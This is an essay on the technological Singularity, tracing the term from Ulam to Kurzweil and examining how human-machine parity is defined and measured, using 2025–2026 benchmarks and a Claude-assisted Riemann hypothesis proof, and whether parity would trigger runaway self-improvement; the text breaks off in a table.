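# The Singularity as parity between machine and human intelligence: whether it is inevitable, and how its date is argued

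## What has been called the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed turning point in history that machine intelligence would bring about. Most short descriptions define it as the moment when machines become as intelligent as people. The writers who popularized the word meant other events, and not all the same one. Some meant a machine far more intelligent than any living person, while others meant change too fast to follow or the joining of human brains to computers. These events could happen together or decades apart, and some might never happen, so an argument that "the Singularity" is close or certain means little without knowing which event it is about.

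Two terms help distinguish these events. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks about as well as people do, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. "Parity" means this rough equality with people. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in almost every field.

### From Ulam to Kurzweil

The earliest known use of "singularity" for a turning point in history is in *John von Neumann* (1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. He borrowed the term from mathematics. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains that a mathematical singularity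 is a point at which the graph of an equation heads off towards infinity and stops giving useful answers, as the fraction 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero.

That sentence is the only evidence for von Neumann's view. Ulam paraphrased the conversation and did not date it. The sentence appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's conversations, right after a remark that people might one day lose interest in science. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines there, although elsewhere in the obituary he describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system.

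The statistician I. J. Good brought machine intelligence into the idea in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that the "survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intellect far behind. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

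A few years earlier, Good (1962) had set a lower threshold for this. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the cost, one with that of a baby. A further small percentage increase in cost would buy a "baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, at which stage science would develop explosively. Since Newton was human, this threshold is at about the top of the human range, while the 1965 threshold is well above it. The general worry is older than both papers. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject.

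Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's machine. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, in a passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond human understanding. An author setting a story more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear war in between, he argued, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

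Ten years later he turned this into a forecast, in a talk at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, claimed that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there:

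- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users, as a single superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Whichever came first, greater-than-human minds would then drive progress on ever shorter timescales, including progress in making still greater minds. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary technical progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbed.

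The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. His argument rests on exponential growth, growth by a constant percentage in each period, so that the doubling time stays fixed. He gives the example of a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. For months the owner sees only tiny patches. He goes on holiday when the pads cover a little under 1 percent of the water, and a few weeks later they have covered the lake, because seven doublings multiply the pads by 128. Kurzweil thought that the rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade. On that assumption, the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year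 2000.

Kurzweil predicted more changes than Vinge did, and more of them involved the human body. Computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that nobody could tell them from a person in a text conversation. Machines would then improve their own designs in a cycle too fast for unaided people to follow. Billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain would extend human thought, until the nonbiological part of human intelligence outweighed the biological part. Kurzweil read von Neumann, generously, as a forerunner. He presented Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann as a quotation and took it to mean that progress is exponential, although Ulam wrote only that it was accelerating.

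### Five meanings

By the mid-2000s, the word "Singularity" had several meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to separate them in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He attributed a modest core claim and a strong one to each school.

The first of his schools is accelerating change. Its advocates argue that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, they also claim that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Kurzweil heads the list of advocates.

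The second heading, the event horizon, includes only Vinge and is named after the boundary around a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones would make the future different in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because anyone able to predict what a superhuman mind would do must be at least as clever. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

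The third school, to which he assigned Good and himself, expects an intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecast of the world in 2099 that extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong horizon claim is right, nobody can make such a forecast, whereas if the strong explosion claim is right, the forecast predicts too little progress, because progress would outpace the old curve as soon as faster minds took over the work.

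Kurzweil comes very close to making this forecast. He puts the nonbiological part of human intelligence at trillions of trillions of times the power of the unaided kind by the end of the century, and says he has found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the horizon. Vinge does not keep strictly to his own school either. In 1995 he told *Wired*, in an interview that Elon University has archived, that he spoke of a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet the essay of 1993 has several pages on what might lie there, from human extinction to minds that copy and merge pieces of themselves. In a later interview with Strange Horizons he softened the claim, and said only that conditions afterwards are probably unknown from a human point of view. The strong horizon claim suits Vinge's slogans better than it suits his practice. (Yudkowsky also credits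 him with coining the word, which is true only of its use for machines. Ulam's sentence is twenty-five years older than the piece in *Omni*.)

Yudkowsky's three schools leave out two meanings. One is the merging of people with machines. Yudkowsky places Kurzweil in the acceleration school, and Kurzweil does use acceleration to argue for his dates, but the event he predicts is this merger. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, describes people extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, so that they merge with AI and multiply their mental power millions of times. Kurzweil writes that this event is what he means by the Singularity.

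The other missing meaning is parity itself, the one that most people have heard.

### Why parity is a different event

Kurzweil gives human-level AI and the Singularity different dates. Since 1999 he has expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, which he treats as the arrival of human-level AI. He puts the Singularity at around 2045. He expects people to start connecting the upper layers of their brains to computers in the 2030s, and he expects this to have enlarged their minds many millions of times over by 2045. A machine could therefore pass the test on schedule and the Singularity, as Kurzweil defines it, could still fail to happen, for instance because surgeons never learned to make the connection safely.

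Kurzweil's own wording is slightly inconsistent. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would begin with the "fifth epoch" in his scheme of history, the epoch of merger, and in 2024 that passing the Turing test would bring humanity into that epoch. Since he expects a machine to pass the test in 2029, the two statements together imply that the Singularity will begin that year. But his explicit definition and date point to the merger and to 2045, and it seems fair to hold him to those.

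Good and Vinge also depart from the popular meaning by defining the event by machines or minds that surpass people. Vinge treats human equivalence as a step towards this event. He wrote that if people can build a machine equal to themselves, there is "little doubt" that they can build a better one shortly afterwards. He may be right, but that is a further claim and needs its own support. Two of his four routes do not require machines to reach parity, because a person with a computer wired closely enough to the brain, or with a biologically improved brain, could be superhuman even if no machine had ever equalled a human being.

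Vinge also distinguished two grades of superhumanity. A "weakly" superhuman mind would be like a human one but run much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after living the equivalent of a thousand years. An AGI on fast hardware would thus be only weakly superhuman. Vinge thought that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

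Progress can also accelerate without the other things that have been called the Singularity. Ulam's sentence doesn't require a thinking machine. Vinge described a future in which hardware became very powerful and then levelled off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. Nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably remember this period as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

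No single author seems to have proposed the popular definition of the Singularity as parity. It is most likely a shortened form of what Vinge and Kurzweil wrote. In a 2001 passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge looked back on the idea and said that if people ever did get a human-equivalent intelligence, "very soon things would be very different". If the delay is short enough, reaching parity is easily confused with the Singularity that follows it. Kurzweil wrote that the most important implication of the Singularity is that technology will "match and then vastly exceed" the best of human traits, and a summary that stops at "match" describes only parity. The same dictionary quotes an example of this blending from the *New Yorker* of April 2011, after the computer system Watson had won at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The magazine described the Singularity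 as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than" humankind, and said it "gets closer all the time". That description already contains both parts of the popular idea, that the Singularity is parity and that it is always approaching. The dictionary's own definition is more careful and has AGI *outpacing* human intelligence.

Defining the Singularity as parity leaves out nearly everything that made the word seem apt. A machine that equalled people and then stayed at that level would matter enormously for work and wages, but it would not by itself set off runaway improvement or make the future unknowable, and it would leave human brains as they are. Parity has one advantage over the grander meanings, which is that one can imagine testing for it by setting machines and people the same tasks. It is hard to think of a test that would show that the future had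 become unknowable. The difference now has some practical importance because several leaders of AI companies publicly said in 2026 that the Singularity had begun. Whether they were right depends a good deal on which of the five events they are taken to have meant.

### Three claims in one

Anyone who says that the Singularity is the coming moment of parity makes three claims, and any one of them could be false even if the other two were true.

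One is that parity is a single level that machines reach on a particular date. Kurzweil himself gives a reason to question this. He writes that a program would have to appear far less intelligent than it was in many areas to pass the Turing test, since answering every mathematical problem instantly and perfectly would give it away. By his account, it would by then be far beyond the best humans in most fields. If so, the machine that is finally "equal" to people will have been ahead of them for years in most respects and behind in a few, and the date of parity depends on which of those few one counts.

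Another is that parity must come. Here too the well-known statements are less absolute than their reputation. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote, on the ground that every advance in automation gives such a competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. That is a conditional, and he took the "if" seriously. The same essay allows that "maybe it won't happen at all", and the list of writings on Vinge's own web page includes a talk of 2007 with the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

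The last claim is that one can estimate the date. Forecasters usually give a median date, the year by which they think the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. Somebody whose median date for AGI is 2045 thinks it is as likely to come later, or never, as to come by then, which is different from predicting that it will come in 2045. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century, so his median date was no later than 2000. Vinge gave a range of years and said he would be surprised if the event fell outside it, and Kurzweil gave an approximate year. The three were also forecasting different events, since Vinge meant greater-than-human intelligence by any route and Kurzweil meant a merger of brains and computers, so they would not have agreed even if they had named the same year.

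## Whether there is one level at which machines equal humans

Anyone who claims that a machine equals a person must first decide what to measure and which person to compare it with. Writers have used different standards, and an AI system can do well by one and badly by another. In the spring of 2025, two researchers reported that GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, had passed a version of the Turing test. That October, another group scored OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, at 57 percent on a scale where 100 percent means artificial general intelligence (AGI).

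### Five definitions of parity

The oldest measure is the imitation game, which Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is which. Turing expected that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute games of this kind for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), with students and paid online participants as interrogators. They took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of its games, so they were right in only 27 percent.

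The researchers had told GPT-4.5 to play a human-like character. Without that instruction, interrogators judged it human 36 percent of the time, still enough to meet Turing's forecast. They judged ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, human 23 percent of the time, which suggests that five minutes of chat is a weak test. The experiment shows that a model can pass for a person in a short conversation. It doesn't test whether the model could do that person's job or remember the interrogator a week later.

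The philosopher David Chalmers set a broader standard in *The Singularity* (2010), defining human-level AI as "at least as intelligent as an average human". He gave no test, because he needed the definition only as a step in an argument about what such machines would lead to. The definition works best if intelligence is a single quantity, or close to one, so that any machine can be compared with the average human. It also sets a fairly low bar for some tasks. The average human cannot write software or prove theorems, so a machine overtakes the average at those tasks long before it rivals a specialist.

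High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much more demanding. Katja Grace and colleagues, who use the term in their surveys of AI researchers, define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" takes in plumbing and surgery, and the people to beat are those who do the work for a living. Because of the condition about cost, a machine that did everything superbly at ten times a human wage would not qualify. (The dates that experts give also shift with the wording of the question.)

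Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The higher levels require matching the top 10 percent of skilled adults, then the top 1 percent, then outperforming everyone. To count as general at a given level, a machine has to reach it on *most* cognitive tasks, and physical tasks are not counted. So a "competent AGI" could still fail badly at a few things that any adult can do.

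The most detailed definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built over a century by finding which test scores rise and fall together. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth a tenth of the total score, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. For example, an examiner may test reasoning by having the system sort cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. The examiner might test long-term memory by asking about the plot of a film that the system watched the previous weekend.

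| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

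GPT-5 scores full marks in two abilities and zero in a third. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged" and point out that developers often disguise the gaps. For example, a model that cannot store memories can appear to have them if someone gives it the whole history of a project each time. This is expensive, and it fails on work that lasts for weeks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar complaint in 2026, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. He compared current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

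The scheme has limits, most of which its designers acknowledge. It leaves out physical skill, its sample questions are in English, and other weights would be just as defensible. A full score requires mastering everything on the list, including calculus and keeping a musical beat, and many well-educated adults would fall short. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, so its total score is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

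### How the choice of average moves the date

Suppose that everyone agreed on the abilities. They would still have to combine the scores. Take an invented system and set the human level at 1 for each ability. The system scores 3.0 in mathematics, 1.5 in factual knowledge, 1.2 in reading, 0.4 in visual reasoning and 0.3 in remembering new events. The arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{3.0+1.5+1.2+0.4+0.3}{5}=1.28,$$

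so by this measure the system has already passed parity. The geometric mean, the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, gives more weight to the low ones:

$$(3.0\times1.5\times1.2\times0.4\times0.3)^{1/5}=0.648^{1/5}\approx0.92.$$

Now the system has nearly reached parity. If its weakest ability sets its score instead, the score is 0.3 and parity is far off.

We can turn these scores into dates by assuming that every ability has been growing by 20 percent a year for some time and will continue to do so. A score of *s* then reaches 1 after ln(1/*s*)/ln(1.2) years, and a negative answer means that it reached 1 in the past.

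| Rule | Score today | When it reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.28 | about 16 months ago |
| Geometric mean | 0.92 | in about 6 months |
| Weakest ability | 0.3 | in about 6 years and 7 months |

The first and last dates are nearly eight years apart, even though all three are based on the same facts. Faster growth narrows the gap. If the abilities doubled every year, all three dates would fall within about two years. Uneven growth can widen the gap without limit. If memory stayed at 0.3 while the other four abilities kept growing by 20 percent a year, the geometric mean would reach 1 in about seven months. The system could still remember hardly anything new, so it would never reach parity by the weakest-ability rule.

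Another weakness of the arithmetic mean is that it depends on what "three times the human level" means, which is clear for typing speed but not for mathematics. If a second examiner scored the same mathematics work at 1.5, the mean would drop from 1.28 to 0.98, and the system would no longer pass. The weakest-ability rule avoids this problem as long as the examiners agree on where the human level lies.

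Most of the problem comes from counting ability above the human level. If scores are capped at 1, the invented system has 1, 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.3, with an arithmetic mean of 0.74. An average of capped scores reaches 1 only when every score does, so all the rules then give the same date of parity, though they still give different measures of how close the system is before that date. Hendrycks and colleagues use such a cap by allowing each ability at most ten points.

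This matters for an objection to their scheme. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that their arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another, when a mind with no long-term memory or no perception could hardly count as general. The alternative is a family of averages,

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where *n* is the number of abilities and *p* controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score on the list. Fourati applied it to GPT-5's published profile and got 58 percent with the arithmetic mean (one point more than in the table above), 16 with the geometric and 0 with the harmonic.

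The figure of 16 depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero for memory storage with a tiny positive value. Replacing it with 1 percent would give about 39. Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which puts GPT-5 at 24 percent and GPT-4 at 7. He sees some support for this in GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

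Since the scores are capped, Fourati agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about what parity would be and disagrees only about how near it is. That disagreement still matters for anyone who predicts a date by extending a curve through such scores. Fourati recalculated the averages with GPT-5's memory storage score raised from 0 to 30 percent and its other scores unchanged, and the stricter averages jumped. One improvement of that kind could make a slow trend look like a sudden arrival. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims that AGI has arrived, does not use a total score. It requires a match across the whole profile for parity, which the systems of 2025 do not achieve.

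A model can get different scores on the same test. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the foundation published two results for OpenAI's newest model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and carries out its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

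The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models with each other, while OpenAI says the model has saturated the test. It is less clear which figure suits a comparison with people. A person uses their own memory on the test, and it isn't obvious why a machine should have to use a poor one when a better one is available. But nobody redesigns a person's memory to suit the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

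### The Riemann proof and the driving lesson

In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis led two well-known figures in AI to opposite conclusions about how intelligent the same machines were. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and states that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If it is true, it sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

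On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of computer code, but no paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a small program called a kernel can check every step against fixed rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that using one computer program to check another's work is not circular here, because Lean's checker is literal, rule-bound software of an older kind than Claude, and programmers have written several versions of the kernel independently, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

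The checking went quickly. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct (quoted in Mint, 2026). (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the checkers had to establish that the code compiled, that it added no extra assumptions, and that the final theorem was the real Riemann hypothesis rather than a weaker statement under the same name. People checked the last point by reading the definitions themselves.

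Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled on the University of Waterloo's computers, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independently written kernel found no errors. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran this version through six kernels, which all accepted it. It would now be unreasonable to doubt that the code proves the hypothesis.

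People are still a long way from understanding the argument. Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Rubinstein has since produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete account for human readers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided whether to pay. Its conditions include publication and at least two years of scrutiny, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. In the same article, Alpöge admits that the widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke.

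In a note quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the right full-scale version, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with the step he expected to astonish other mathematicians, a choice of how long a certain chain of constructions should be. So the proof came from a machine working with an expert who knew how to direct it. On the same day, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

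Two days after the announcement, the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the Singularity. El Cronista (2026) notes that he did not name the model or offer specific evidence in the post, although he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before. Other technology executives had made similar announcements earlier in 2026, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already complained, in a passage The Week quotes, that none of them had defined what they meant.

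Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk the same day (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that there is still no "level 5" self-driving car, meaning one that needs no human help in any conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, he wrote, while the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars better than human drivers are already carrying passengers.

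The proof shows that a machine working with an expert has done something in mathematics that no human had managed in 167 years, but this is evidence about parity in only one ability. It does not meet the HLMI standard even for mathematical research, because HLMI requires machines to work unaided. OpenAI's release of several hundred mathematical results in October comes closer to unaided work, since most came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres summarizes. The proof adds nothing to the mathematics score on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, because GPT-5 already had full marks. Superintelligence would require similar feats in almost every other field.

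Whether LeCun's evidence counts against parity also depends on the definition. Driving and handling objects count under HLMI, so if he is right about them, machines have not reached that standard. But *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical skill, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, under whose definition a system could get full marks without being able to tie a shoelace. His driving example also mixes how well a machine drives, which the objection about robotaxis concerns, with how much practice it needs to learn, which the objection about the teenager's 17 years concerns. A car might drive more safely than people and still need a million times the practice, so whether it had equalled them at driving would depend on which of the two was measured.

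Whether Claude's success in mathematics will carry over to other abilities is unknown. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, so a model that solves the hardest problems might still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to work for anything that one can definitely test. The two views are close, because software can definitively check a proof but not a wedding plan. If Yudkowsky is right, testable abilities may pull further ahead of the rest, and the profile of abilities could become more uneven than it was in 2025.

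### Whether there is a ladder at all

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison. In an article for The Conversation, which The Week summarizes, they write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Machines far exceed people at some tasks and are hopeless at others that any child can do, so for Riemer and Peter it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. They think people ask because the systems talk fluently, as humans do, which leads listeners to assume that there is a mind behind the speech and to imagine that it is catching up with theirs.

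The Riemann case supports them in one respect. Proving the hypothesis is much harder for people than learning to drive, yet machines proved it before they could drive everywhere that people can. Forecasters may also have been judging difficulty by what is hard for people. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the announcement they still expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035.

Some evidence does support a single scale of ability. Since 1904 psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this with a single general factor, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one factor accounted for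 90 percent of the variation. On the face of it, a single scale captures the differences among AI models much better than those among people.

The figure should be discounted somewhat because newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, and this alone produces strong correlations, as Krakauer points out. Developers also train their models on much the same text and tune them to the same benchmarks. The pattern seems to be weakening too, though there are too few recent models to establish this. On a set of four benchmarks, the single factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among the four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that specialize in step-by-step reasoning.

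A single scale that ranked machines perfectly would not by itself give humans one position on it. For example, four successive models might score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of two tests, so that a single factor explains all the differences in their scores. If people average 30 on the first test and 90 on the second, the second model already beats them on the first test, but even the fourth trails them on the second. Krakauer's correlations show that models improve at many things together, but not whether they pass the human level on those things at the same time. Riemer and Peter seem to be right on this point.

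One can accept all this and still ask for a date. Suppose that somebody draws up a list of abilities, fixes a human level for each, and writes $T_i$ for the date when a machine first matches people at ability *i*. If machines never lose an ability once they have it, then by the latest of these dates,

$$T=\max(T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n),$$

machines have matched every ability on the list. This needs no ladder and no average, and nobody has to decide how many points of memory a point of mathematics is worth. An uneven profile only spreads the individual dates out.

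This seems a good reply, but it supports a weaker claim than the popular idea of parity. It assumes that every $T_i$ exists, meaning that machines eventually match every ability on the list. It also allows a different machine to supply each ability, such as a calculator for arithmetic and a robot for housework, whereas most people who talk about parity have a single system in mind, which could come later. The dates may also be very far apart. Machines overtook people at arithmetic in the middle of the twentieth century, so on any list that includes it, the crossing has already taken about eighty years.

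The date *T* depends most of all on which abilities are on the list. Adding an ability can only leave *T* unchanged or make it later. *T* might fall years before a robot can clear up a stranger's kitchen if the list omits physical skills, but not if it includes them. Two people who agree about everything machines can do may therefore give different dates in good faith, and anyone who adds an ability after machines have matched the others can move the date again.

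## Whether parity would start runaway improvement

Many people care about the date of parity because they expect machines as intelligent as humans to start building better machines, faster and faster. If they are right, machines could keep improving after parity without human help.

Good argued that if people can design a machine that surpasses everyone at designing machines, that machine could design a better one than itself. Its successor could do the same, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

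Good's argument has two gaps. It starts with a machine that is better than its designers, because one that only equals them has no advantage, and it doesn't explain how machines would get past parity. It also doesn't show how much better each machine would be than the one before.

### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) has a premise for each gap, after a first premise that there will be AI, meaning AI of at least human level. The second premise is that AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that AI+ will lead to AI++, which exceeds that human by as much as the human exceeds a mouse. In both premises, the next level comes "soon after" the last, meaning within decades, unless a catastrophe or a decision to stop intervenes.

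Whether the second premise holds depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having babies produces human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve the process to produce greater intelligence. Copying a brain neuron by neuron onto a computer isn't clearly extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If an extendible method produces AI, improving that method should produce AI+.

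Developers took the machine-learning route, so it seems plausible that a method that reaches parity could be extended beyond it. People could do all the extending, so machines wouldn't need to improve themselves. But a method that is easy to extend in mathematics, where software can check a proof, may be hard to extend in abilities that nobody knows how to test. Machines might then stay just short of people in those abilities for a long time.

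For the third premise, Chalmers relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. In Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The machines then improve for ever without getting more than about 21 percent above the starting level. Only the first case is an explosion, although in both cases every machine builds a better one, as Good said it would.

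A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences made the same point with a parody, which Chalmers retells in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries on his paper. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One flaw, as Chalmers notes, is that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching.

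Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the thesis. He observes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument for the thesis and regrets that none of his commentators took it up.

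### The feedback equation

The halving example can be put more generally:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA^{p}$$

Here *A* is the machines' ability at the work of improving machines, *t* is time in years, and *dA/dt* is how fast *A* rises. The constant *k* sets the overall pace and includes factors outside the feedback loop, such as the number of human researchers. The exponent *p* is the strength of the feedback, so when *A* rises by 1 percent, *dA/dt* rises by about *p* percent. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of $kA^{p-1}$, which falls as *A* rises if *p* is below 1, stays constant if *p* is 1, and increases if *p* is above 1.

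Let *A* start at 1 and let *k* be 0.1, so that growth begins at 10 percent a year whatever *p* is.

| *p* | *A* after 5 years | After 9 years | After 10 years | Yearly growth rate once *A* reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 5% |
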